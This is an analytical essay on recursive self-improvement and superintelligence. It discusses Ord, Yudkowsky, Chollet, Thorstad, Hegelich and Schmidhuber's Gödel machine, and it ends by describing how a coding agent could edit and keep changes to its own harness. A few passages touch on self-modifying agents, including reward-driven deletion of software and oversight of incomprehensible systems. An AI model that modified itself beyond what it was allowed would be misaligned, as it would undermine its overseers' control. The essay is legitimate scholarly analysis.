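**Ordinary engineering.** People can keep inventing better algorithms, as they have since the 1950s, but they now use AI tools to do it. Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Yampolskiy says that scientists who use improving software to develop AI aren't really engaging in self-improvement, because the scientists themselves stay the same. Ord applies the term even where people still do almost all of the work. On Ord's definition, it is close to trivially true that superintelligence will require recursive self-improvement from now on, since no leading developer is likely to give up AI tools. Nobody has shown that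 it is true on the stricter definition in *From Grind to Grasp*, which requires each successor to make further improvements larger or achievable with fewer resources.

### Does self-play count?

In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game, adjusts its weights to favor moves that led to wins, and plays the next games with the adjusted weights. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, without studying human games, and after three days it was far better than any person.

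AlphaGo Zero's training forms a loop, because as the program improves it becomes a stronger opponent for itself and so keeps learning from its games. But engineers wrote the procedure that turns games into new weights, and that procedure doesn't change during training. Yampolskiy cites Yudkowsky's term for this arrangement, "non-recursive optimization", in which one part of a system optimises another. Getting better at Go also doesn't make AlphaGo Zero any better at designing Go programs. It improves itself recursively on a loose definition, since each gain helps to produce the next, but probably not on a strict one, because a stronger opponent makes further gains possible without making them easier to achieve.

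Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a starter system that would go on to design better AIs. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he writes that he sees nothing in AlphaGo Zero that he would remotely consider a seed AI. If he is right, a program can become superhuman in at least one field, Go, without recursive self-improvement.

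He then asks why an "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass people at reasoning and science in the same way. One difficulty is that Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so a program can play a million games overnight and learn from every result. It has no similarly fast way to learn whether a peace treaty would hold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the same problem about more recent systems, whose progress has relied heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

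### Chollet against Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in an essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He sees intelligence as belonging to a whole system of brain, body, tools and culture, and compares improving the brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory. He argues that no individual could build a superhuman AI. He expects civilisation to build it over a long time, and he thinks the resulting AIs will be no more able than any one person to develop something greater than themselves. This is the same gap between one engineer and a thousand that appears in Good's argument, except that Chollet compares the individual with all of civilisation.

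Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, which would make superintelligence hard to define. He cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes worlds in which a coin that has come up heads a thousand times is no more likely to come up heads again. Our world isn't like that, so a mind that notices patterns can do well at many things, including some, like walking on the Moon, that its ancestors never had to do.

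Yudkowsky said that Chollet's argument about civilisation needs a rule that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has after a lot of effort. Deep Blue had already broken that rule at chess, and AlphaGo Zero broke it at Go. Even a person can sometimes beat a crowd, as the chess champion Garry Kasparov did when he won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online under four chess masters. Yudkowsky suspected that human speech is too slow to join many brains into a single good brain.

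These examples refute the general rule, but they don't show that designing AI is like playing chess, where nobody has to wait for an expensive experiment before making a move. Yudkowsky partly allows for such delays. He guesses that making AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress by a factor of only 50, since they would still have to wait for their computers, and that making the computers a thousand times faster would speed it up by a factor of 5 at most. It is hard to believe that the factor for faster brains should be 1, which is roughly what Chollet's claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" would imply.

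Chollet's last main point was that recursive self-improvement is common but rarely explosive. Manufacturing robots can help make better manufacturing robots, invested money earns more money to invest, and scientists build instruments that advance science, yet by his measure science advances only linearly. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially, and that feedback loops run at very different speeds, including very fast ones such as the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon.

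Still, neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky treats self-improvement by a single machine as necessary. Chollet expects civilisation to produce superhuman AI without it. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky calls recursive self-improvement "only one input into the general questions of capability gain" and says another is how much a system's power grows when it simply gets more resources.

### Would the growth keep accelerating?

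Many accounts of self-improvement also claim that it would be very fast. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such claims have little support. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects only to the idea that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

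His opening objection is about the burden of proof. Growth like this would be extraordinary, so its defenders owe extraordinary evidence. He then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the whole algorithm runs only ten times faster.
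- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and there is a limit to how much energy a circuit can take without overheating.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the hardware under it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

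Thorstad also finds the proportionality thesis poorly supported. Chalmers's main evidence is that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. The second reply doesn't affect Good's argument, because Good's machine is by definition better than people at design.

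Bostrom's model divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the system's resistance to improvement:

$$\text{rate of intelligence change} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

If a system's effort is proportional to its intelligence $I$ and recalcitrance stays constant, $I$ grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as $1/I$, $I$ grows at a rate proportional to $I^2$ and reaches infinity in a finite time. Bostrom used Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, to support the case for falling recalcitrance, assuming that researchers had sustained the doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that doubling hardware capacity took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so recalcitrance was rising.

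I find most of this persuasive as a case against a sure explosion, with one exception.

Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in measures including the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that the same gains are exponential when measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength, which rise tenfold with every 400 Elo points.

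Thorstad's objections also make superintelligence without self-improvement look less likely. If every advance takes more research than the last, human researchers will slow down too. The chip industry kept Moore's law going by adding far more labour and money, but the supply of people is limited. AI systems that do research would be the obvious way to make up the shortage. The difficulty of finding new ideas therefore makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but it also makes it more likely that people will need AI's help to get far.

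### Six months, three months, six weeks

Ord asks how long each cycle of recursive self-improvement takes. He calls this the generation time, which for a line of AI systems is the time one system takes to produce the next.

Suppose that every generation doubles some measure of capability. If each takes six months, capability after $t$ months is $2^{t/6}$ times what it was at the start, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now suppose that each generation takes half as long as the one before, so that the steps last 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. The total time for $n$ generations is

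$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \cdots + \frac{6}{2^{n-1}} = 12\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right) \text{ months},$$

which is always less than 12, however large $n$ is.

| Generations | Capability, relative to the start | Time if every step takes 6 months | Time if each step takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 8 | 18 months | 10.5 months |
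| 10 | 1,024 | 5 years | About 9 hours short of 12 months |
| 20 | About 1 million | 10 years | About 30 seconds short of 12 months |

The gain per generation is the same in both columns, and only the timing differs. Ord proves that capability passes every finite level by a fixed date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound over the generations. Larger gains can't make up for generations that take too long. If every generation takes six months, or even one second, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If generation times shrink fast enough, adding one unit per generation is sufficient.

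Steps can also shrink too slowly. If the first generation takes 6 months, the second 6/2, the third 6/3 and so on, the total time has no limit. Ten generations take about 18 months and a thousand take about 45. Capability still grows faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Ord thinks this general type of growth deserves more attention than it has had.

The last row of the table shows why we shouldn't expect the halving to continue. The twentieth generation would have to design, build and test its successor in about 30 seconds. Some loops are that short, such as when an AI system rewrites the software around itself, but Ord expects those to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Better training methods take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. If the generation time in the example couldn't fall below one month, capability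 would settle into doubling every month, which is far too slow for a singularity but still alarmingly fast. After two years, capability would have reached about 65,000 times its starting level, compared with 16 times that level if it had kept doubling every six months.

### Why speed doesn't settle the definition

Two laboratories could end up with exactly the same file of weights, one after a succession of AI systems designed it within a year, and the other after human engineers worked on it for eighty years without using AI. The two systems would give the same answers to the same questions, so a definition based on performance must call both of them superintelligent or neither. A definition that included how a system was developed would have to classify two identical systems differently. Chojecki's AAI-5 requires continued self-improvement, but it would still treat the two alike because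 it concerns what a system goes on to do.

In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his earlier article with the same main title, Chalmers likewise defines superintelligence by its level of intelligence and an intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it. He had also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design faster processors. Either could happen without the other, and a speed explosion alone would only make a machine think the same kind of thoughts faster.

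Very fast growth can also stop short of superintelligence. Ord lists several possible ceilings, from the limits of the training data to defects in the system that began the process. Some measures can also become infinite without the system becoming much more capable. For example, if a program that sorts invoices stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but it still can't do other tasks, such as chemistry.

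Slow growth can also eventually produce superintelligence. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. That is too slow to count as an explosion, but the resulting machine would be just as superintelligent as one that reached the same level within days.

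## Must a superintelligence be able to extend its own concepts?

A machine could perhaps outperform every expert without building a better machine, but it seems less likely to do so without forming new concepts, because experts sometimes succeed by inventing them. For example, explaining radio waves required the concept of the electromagnetic field, which physicists did not have in 1800. A machine limited to the concepts of 1800 would have done worse than the physicists who later developed that concept.

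Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. Hegelich and colleagues argue that open-ended intelligence must keep replacing its own framework of concepts. These claims are stronger because they describe a process that never ends, whereas the radio example requires only an occasional new concept.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI must be capable of open-ended invention. They reason that people and societies build up knowledge and technology through such invention, and that a superhuman AI, by definition, does a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match.

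They also doubt that developers can reach superhuman AI just by training on ever more existing data. Good text and images may run out, and people seldom write down how an idea develops from start to finish, so a model has few examples of that process to learn from. They expect a superhuman AI to propose explanations, test them against evidence and choose what to learn from next.

Their two conditions for open-endedness, novelty and learnability, have exact definitions. Imagine an observer who has seen the first $t$ things in the sequence that a system produces and tries to predict a later one, number $T$. The size of the observer's error is $\ell(t,T)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for its average over chance. The sequence is novel if

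$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, whatever the observer has seen so far, and whichever later item they pick, an item that is even harder to predict comes after it. The sequence is learnable if, for every $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that seeing more of the sequence always helps.

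Suppose a research student tries to predict another laboratory's later papers. After reading five papers, the student has an average error of 4 on paper 20 and 7 on paper 40. After ten, the errors fall to 3 and 5. The example meets the condition for novelty because the later paper is harder to predict. It is also learnable, since reading more papers makes both easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails the test. The observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely. After that, individual dots are still unpredictable, but the average error stays constant. Later dots are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static isn't novel. If someone keeps switching the television to a channel with a new, arbitrary pattern, the observer keeps being surprised. But the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

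Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended. It produces a series of new strategies during training. Experts find its moves surprising and can improve their own play by studying them, but its later strategies beat even people who have studied the earlier ones. AlphaGo does this only in Go, so it can't help answer questions that combine ideas from several sciences.

AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world, is broader. Its world has 25 billion task variants, and the training procedure favours those from which the agent can learn most. An observer sees AdA acquire one new skill after another during training, but the novelty starts to level off after about a month because the range of tasks and the agent's neural network are both too limited. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA finitely open-ended, with that month as its time horizon.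 An infinitely open-ended system remains open-ended over any length of time.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" (2024) does not count large language models as open-ended, because developers typically train such a model on a fixed set of data, and an observer who could model that data would eventually stop finding anything new in the model's output. The paper allows for two exceptions. Developers retrain models on new data from time to time, and a model might keep combining ideas in its context if something outside it could check the results.

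### Whose surprise counts?

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy for Go would never find AlphaZero's play novel. An average player would find it novel early on, but eventually it would become too strange to learn from. So AlphaZero can be open-ended for an expert but not for the oracle or the average player.

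Open-endedness is an awkward requirement for superintelligence because it depends on what an observer can learn. Suppose a machine proves theorems that no mathematician can follow, even after years of study, and engineers use the results to build things that work. The machine is better at mathematics than any person, but it is not open-ended for human observers, because nobody learns to anticipate the next theorem by studying the earlier ones. A machine could even stop being open-ended for human observers by improving, if its work became too advanced for them to learn from.

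Hughes and colleagues accept that such a system would stop being open-ended for people. They see this as a danger, because people can't supervise what they don't understand, and they want developers to build systems that help human observers keep understanding them. This is a sensible request, but it doesn't show that an incomprehensible superintelligence is impossible.

The definition also allows the observer to be the machine itself, as when AlphaGo learns from its own games. But a program that had reached perfect play in Go and stuck to one strategy could predict all its own moves, and it would still beat everybody.

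Open-endedness is also possible without new concepts. Hughes and colleagues describe someone reading a well-ordered series of increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles. The series can be novel and learnable until the reader starts to forget the earlier articles, even though all the articles were written before the reader began.

### How long must the novelty last?

The argument also doesn't show that a superintelligence must be able to make discoveries forever. To surpass every scientist, a machine only has to make better discoveries than they do for as long as they work. If it did so for fifty years, which is longer than most careers, and then ran out of ideas, it would still have surpassed them all. It would be finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of fifty years. Comparing the machine with humanity as a whole makes the period longer, but nobody knows whether human invention can go on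 forever.

Still, some tasks require new concepts, and people can form them, so a machine that beats people at every task must either be able to form them too or already have them. The finished machine, which outperforms every expert and never changes, might conceivably start with every concept that human scientists will think of in the next century. But someone could show it a signal from a new telescope that fits none of those concepts. To do better than the astronomers, it would have to form a new concept in its context, even if it lost that concept when the task ended.

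That is enough to count as epistemic self-extension. The extension doesn't have to be permanent or begin an endless series of extensions.

### Questions that a framework cannot settle

Hegelich and colleagues want progress without end, and they begin by arguing that a system with a fixed purpose must level off. If more experience never makes the system worse, and there is a limit to how well anything could serve that purpose, the system's performance rises towards the limit and then stops improving. More computing power doesn't raise the limit. They conclude that a system has to change its purposes to keep making progress.

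But the limit may be far above human ability. A chess program's fixed purpose is to win at chess, and its limit is perfect play. It can beat every human player without playing perfectly.

They then use logic to represent a system's framework at each stage as a language with a set of axioms and rules of proof. Some questions are open because the system hasn't finished working them out. Others are undecidable, meaning that the axioms don't settle them. A theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened, shows that a consistent framework always has undecidable questions if it includes enough arithmetic and a program could list its axioms.

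Geometry gives a simple picture of an undecidable question. Take a line and a point that is not on it. How many lines through the point never meet the first line? Euclid's other axioms leave this open. If a mathematician adds the answer "exactly one", the result is ordinary school geometry. Adding "more than one" gives hyperbolic geometry, which is just as consistent. (Elementary geometry is simpler than the frameworks in Gödel's theorem, but the choice is of the same kind.)

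For Hegelich and colleagues, undecidable questions are what drives a system to extend itself. It does so in steps:

1. The system tries to answer a question and gets stuck.
2. The failed attempt shows which smaller questions the answer depends on.
3. For one of these, the system builds two candidate successors, one that assumes "yes" and one that assumes "no". Each must be able to describe the framework it came from.
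4. The system discards any candidate that turns out to contradict itself, and chooses among the others according to its purposes.
5. The new framework has undecidable questions of its own, so the system can start again.

At the third step, the system cannot always tell whether the smaller question is undecidable or just difficult. If there is a proof the system hasn't found, one of the two candidates contains a contradiction and the other only adds a shortcut. If the question is undecidable, both candidates are consistent. Ten undecidable questions that don't depend on one another give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, consistent ways to continue.

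As they acknowledge, this shows only that a system can always continue, and a series of frameworks may go on forever without any progress. For example, a program of a few lines can start with ordinary arithmetic and, at each stage, add the statement that the framework so far contains no contradiction. Gödel also proved that a consistent framework of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so every stage settles something that the previous one left open, but the program is clearly not a growing mind.

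### The Gödel machine

Hegelich and colleagues contrast their proposal with a well-known design for a self-improving program. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would be useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the known properties of its environment, and its utility function, which measures success. The search program tries possible rewrites of the machine's code together with possible proofs. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now would bring more expected utility than leaving the code unchanged, the machine makes the rewrite. A rewrite can also replace the search program.

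In this comparison, leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for something better, so the machine doesn't accept the first small gain if it would do better by waiting. But waiting can also leave it worse off. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should change its plans and leave now, and work out the details of the route later.

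A Gödel machine does not necessarily become more intelligent. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the search for proofs. This would be an improvement by its own measure but would leave it less able to do anything else.

The machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. It can replace its axioms with theorems that follow from them, and it can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. Hegelich and colleagues object that such a system never gets beyond what its first axioms imply. They want a system to adopt a new framework without proof, and they accept that it will sometimes choose badly.

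Schmidhuber anticipates this objection and replies that if nobody can prove that a change is useful, people can't do much either. But people adopt unproved ideas all the time. For example, biologists worked with the concept of a gene for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. A Gödel machine can also try unproved ideas, because it only has to prove that trying an idea is worthwhile on average, not that the idea is right. How much the need for proof limits the machine depends on what its axioms and observations allow it to prove about such gambles.

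### A bound on novelty

Hegelich and colleagues rule out endless series of frameworks that add nothing new by assuming that every new framework contains something no program could have worked out from the earlier ones. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A list of a million coin toss results almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself can print it.

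Let $H_n$ be the history of all the frameworks up to number $n$. The novelty assumption is that each new framework adds at least $c$ bits that aren't computable from the history before it, plus a small allowance that grows with the logarithm of $n$. The complexity of the history must then keep growing:

$$K(H_n) \geq K(H_0) + cn.$$

Now take a closed system with a fixed starting state and a fixed rule for getting from each state to the next. Anyone who has a description of both can run the system again and reproduce its whole history up to stage $n$. They need to know only the starting state, the rule and the number $n$, so

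$$K(H_n) \leq K(\text{rule, start}) + 2\log_2 n + \text{a constant}.$$

The term $2\log_2 n$ is the space needed to write down $n$. The first expression grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only with the logarithm of $n$, so the first eventually exceeds the second. This proves the theorem that no fixed closed system can satisfy the novelty assumption forever.

Suppose the rule and starting state take a million bits to describe, and each extension has to add 10 new bits. If we ignore the constant and the complexity of the first framework, we get the following numbers.

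| Extensions | Bits of novelty required | Most bits the system can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,020 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,033 |
| 100,004 | 1,000,040 | 1,000,033 |
| 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,035 |

The system reaches the bound after about 100,000 extensions, which would take about 274 years at one a day. A million bits is also very little. A neural network with a trillion 16-bit weights could contain up to 16 trillion bits, enough for 1.6 trillion extensions of this size, or about 50,000 years of extensions at one per second.

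The theorem therefore implies little about what a system can achieve in a finite time, and a superintelligence needs to achieve only finitely many things to outperform everyone. The proof also does not refer to human ability.

### Closed systems, people included

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the novelty assumption. A fixed closed system can produce only what its starting description determines, while the assumption requires an endless supply of things that no such description determines.

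The theorem also applies whether or not a system rewrites itself. Hegelich and colleagues list four things that might change to allow endless novelty: the system's language, its rules, its description of itself and the information it gets from outside. But a sealed system's starting state already determines any changes it makes to its own language or rules, and anyone could reproduce them by running it again. Of the four, only information from outside raises the bound.

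They accept that every physical thinker, including a person, is fixed in the relevant sense. Humanity would be subject to the same bound if it were a closed system that a computer could simulate. If the theorem showed that a machine with fixed weights couldn't be superintelligent, it would also show that a machine that rewrote its weights every night couldn't be, and that people couldn't be open-ended.

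In practice, neither people nor AI systems are closed. A machine connected to a telescope, a laboratory or the internet receives new data, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A Gödel machine isn't closed either. Schmidhuber designed it to take continual input from its environment, and its proofs can refer to that input.

However, new data can satisfy the assumption too easily. Suppose a system has plenty of undecidable questions and settles them by tossing coins. No program could have predicted each result from the earlier ones, so if the system tosses enough coins at each stage, it will almost certainly satisfy the novelty assumption. This is the same problem as the noisy television, with random axioms instead of random dots. Hegelich and colleagues would say that a real thinker chooses according to its purposes, but Kolmogorov complexity only measures whether a program could have predicted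 the choice.

### New concepts without new information

Kolmogorov complexity also undercounts what a system gains by thinking. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method can both be described briefly. A fully trained AlphaZero therefore contains hardly more information, by this measure, than the descriptions of those rules and that method. Yet it plays better than any person, and people have learned new things about chess from it.

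This is because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the computation needed to turn a description into the thing it describes. Someone with unlimited computing power could run AlphaZero's training instantly, so a description of AlphaZero would be as good to them as AlphaZero itself. Anyone else would need thousands of hours on specialised chips to run that training. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from some data.

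They tested it on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify one. They ran three of the rules for 48 steps from random starting rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. The model learned it quickly and there was little to learn.
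- Rule 30 produces rows that look random. The model found almost nothing that it could use.
- Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder. The model improved slowly and learned a lot of structure.

All three rules are equally short, so length doesn't explain why only one of them gave the model so much to learn.

Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, shows how limited computing power can require new concepts. Its rules refer only to cells and their neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the board and collide with one another. Someone with enough computing power can work out the future of the board cell by cell. Someone with less has to notice the gliders, learn how fast they move and find out what happens when they meet. Their theory of the board is longer than the rules that generate it, and it uses a concept, "glider", that doesn't appear in those rules.

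Forming the concept of a glider is self-extension in the sense used here, because it lets the observer ask which gliders will collide. A sealed machine with a short program could form such concepts in one artificial world after another without violating the theorem of Hegelich and colleagues. Much of mathematics is similar. Theorems, including those that AI systems proved in 2026, follow from their axioms, but people still had to invent concepts to find many of the proofs.

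So a machine can violate the novelty assumption and still form concepts that nobody has had before. This weakens the case for treating endless new information as the sign that a mind can extend itself.

### Does an endless notebook help?

Hegelich and colleagues also ask whether a group of agents could do what a single agent cannot. A group with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so without outside input it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on.

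They propose to avoid this with a shared external memory of unlimited size, and state that the group's history is then not bounded by the number of states its members can be in. They prove that the group no longer has to repeat itself, but not that it produces more information. For example, a program that writes 1, 2, 3 and so on in an endless notebook never repeats itself, but a few lines of code describe everything it will write.

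The bound on information therefore still applies. The paper explicitly states that a group of finitely many fixed systems still falls under the theorem, although its emphasis on memory could suggest otherwise.

Members of a group with no outside input can still surprise one another for a while. Ten agents of a million bits each hold at most ten million bits between them, so one agent could keep learning from the other nine long after it had exhausted its own resources. At 10 bits per extension, the group could make about a million extensions, compared with 100,000 for a single agent. To go further, at least one member has to get information from outside the group. Hegelich and colleagues similarly trace an agent's novelty to different agents attending to different signals from the world and passing on what they find. The shared memory keeps those findings available, but whether such notes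 can replace a change inside the machine is a separate question.

### Explanations

The physicist David Deutsch gives a different reason to think that new concepts matter. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. On this view, a machine could surpass people only by thinking faster or keeping more in mind, so it could not be as far above them as they are above chimpanzees.

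If Deutsch is right, a machine would still have to be a universal explainer to match people. Superintelligence would therefore require the ability to create new explanations, but so would ordinary human intelligence, and this ability isn't what would make a machine superintelligent. His view also answers Hall's worry that speeding up an average human mind might be as useless as speeding up a chimpanzee's. On his view, people are universal explainers, unlike chimpanzees, so only a person would benefit from having a million years to think.

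*What Breadth Reaches*, an essay by Łukasz Stafiniak and Anthropic's AI model Claude, describes Deutsch's view that present AI systems don't create knowledge. He thinks people create it by guessing at explanations and then criticising them. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its parts would spoil it. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons in this way, whereas a myth about a sad goddess would work equally well with an angry one. He thinks current systems only extend the patterns in their training data. Because brains are physical, he expects that a computer could in principle do whatever they do, so he doesn't attribute this limitation to the systems being machines.

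Stafiniak and Claude raise an objection based on evolution. Deutsch accepts that evolution creates knowledge, even though mutations are blind, because natural selection removes the ones that don't work. Training a neural network also makes changes and keeps those that reduce the error, and the result is also hard to vary, since disturbing the weights makes the network worse. Unlike mutation, training calculates which way to adjust each weight, but it is hard to see why that would make it create less knowledge.

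Deutsch could reply that training rewards accurate predictions, and an accurate prediction isn't an explanation. Stafiniak and Claude doubt that evolution rewards explanations either, but they leave the matter open.

Researchers could test whether a model can extend its own concepts by removing every mention of genetics from its training data and then giving it Gregor Mendel's counts of tall and short pea plants. If the model proposed that each plant carries two hereditary factors and passes on one of them, it would be hard to dismiss this as extending a familiar pattern. Failure would be less informative, because most people who looked at pea plants before Mendel didn't think of this either.

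### Is there a threshold, or a ceiling?

Some people expect a sudden change when machines can build new concepts out of concepts they have made themselves. They think that until then, a system's methods will need correction from outside, through trial and error or further training. Afterwards, the system could keep building on its own concepts and enter an unfamiliar field without help. They add that existing data may be enough to work out many undiscovered laws and techniques. If so, a machine could find these by thinking, much faster than scientists could by doing experiments.

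They point to protein folding, where AI found better ways to predict the shapes of proteins from data that scientists already had. This is good evidence that people overlook a lot in their own data, but poor evidence for a threshold, because the systems were narrow ones that developers had trained for this task. Nobody thinks they had learned to enter unfamiliar fields on their own.

There may also be a threshold without a jump, because a system's concepts could gradually become more general until it could handle any field. AI research already has feedback loops, since better AI helps researchers build better AI. Those who expect a jump need a reason to think that this additional loop would be much stronger than the existing ones.

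Others deny that there is any higher kind of thinking for a machine to reach. Like Deutsch, they expect machines to have more speed, memory and copies, but to think in the same basic ways as people. They suspect that if a machine couldn't explain its output to a patient human being, even in principle, that output would just be noise, not something intelligent.

People can easily test whether a machine's output is noise, though, by seeing whether it works. If a machine correctly predicts every earthquake for ten years, people can be sure that its forecasts aren't noise without understanding how it makes them. And even if a machine could explain its method in principle, the explanation might take ten thousand years to hear, so people would still have to do without it.

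A mind could also form new concepts without gaining new ways of thinking, by using the basic operations it already has. Similarly, a computer's processor has a fixed and fairly small set of basic instructions, but programmers have used such instructions to write everything from payroll software to AlphaZero.

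## What must a system already be able to do in order to improve or extend itself?

A processor with a fixed set of instructions can run any program, but it doesn't write programs. Someone has to notice that a new one is needed, write it and check that it works. A system that improves itself or expands its own concepts has to do these jobs, or leave some of them to people or other machines. Several writers argue that these jobs require abilities that current AI systems lack.

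### One cycle of self-improvement

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits programs. Its harness, which contains the model's instructions and tools, is also a program, so the agent can edit that too. Suppose an agent often gets dates wrong. One cycle of self-improvement would go like this:

1. The agent notices a limit. It has to keep track of its failures and see that many of them involve dates. Otherwise it will keep making the same mistake, or spend its effort on parts that already work.
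2. It works out which part is responsible. The fault could be in the model's weights, in its instructions, or in a tool that reads 3/4 as 4 March when the user meant 3 April. To tell these apart, the agent needs some description of its own parts and what they do. Without one, it can only make changes at random.
3. It proposes a change. This takes enough programming skill to write a plausible repair. An agent without that skill is like a patient who knows which tooth hurts but can't fill it.
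4. It tests the change. This takes a measure of success that rises when the agent gets better and falls when it gets worse. Without one, the agent can't tell a repair from new damage.
5. It keeps the change. The agent needs somewhere to store the repair and permission to install it, or the repair will disappear when the session ends.
6. It builds on the change. For example, it may now be able to read the dates in its own error logs, which makes the next fault easier to find. If nothing like this happens, the agent collects separate repairs and never gets better at making them.

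The last step makes the process recursive. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses Duan and colleagues' distinction between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural when a change that the system has kept controls a later round of improvement. It is effective when the change also produces better successors on a comparable budget, according to an independent assessment. An agent that rewrites its checklist for finding faults achieves structural recursion as soon as it uses the new checklist, even if the old one was better.

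*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a simulated robot agent that could edit its harness and that improved across tasks. The agent also adopted one change to how it made improvements, but repeated runs didn't establish that the change helped.

Self-extension involves the same steps, but some of them are harder. The program that describes fevers only by temperature, duration and season can't find the concept of a carrier by inspecting those three properties, because none of them is faulty. It may not notice a limit, since its predictions may still be improving slightly each week. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, suggests measuring whether a system can abandon a line of work while its scores are still rising, in cases where later events show that it was right to do so. A program that always waited for its scores to stop rising might spend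 years refining predictions based on the same three properties.

### Who has to do each step?

In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) divide control over an agent's learning into knowing what the agent can do, planning what and how it will learn, and evaluating the results. They call this control intrinsic if the agent makes these decisions and extrinsic if people have fixed them in advance.

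In STaR, a language model attempts reasoning problems, and a training procedure adjusts its weights using the attempts that reached correct answers. People chose the problems and the procedure, so control over the learning lies mostly outside the model. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, controls more of its own learning. It writes new skills as short programs, keeps track of the skills it has and chooses its next goals, but it can't change how it learns skills.

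Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed procedures to fail when an agent outgrows them or enters a new field. They point out that Voyager did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum, though they accept that their general claim needs systematic studies. Even if they are right, people could make most of the decisions at first and the agent could take over later.

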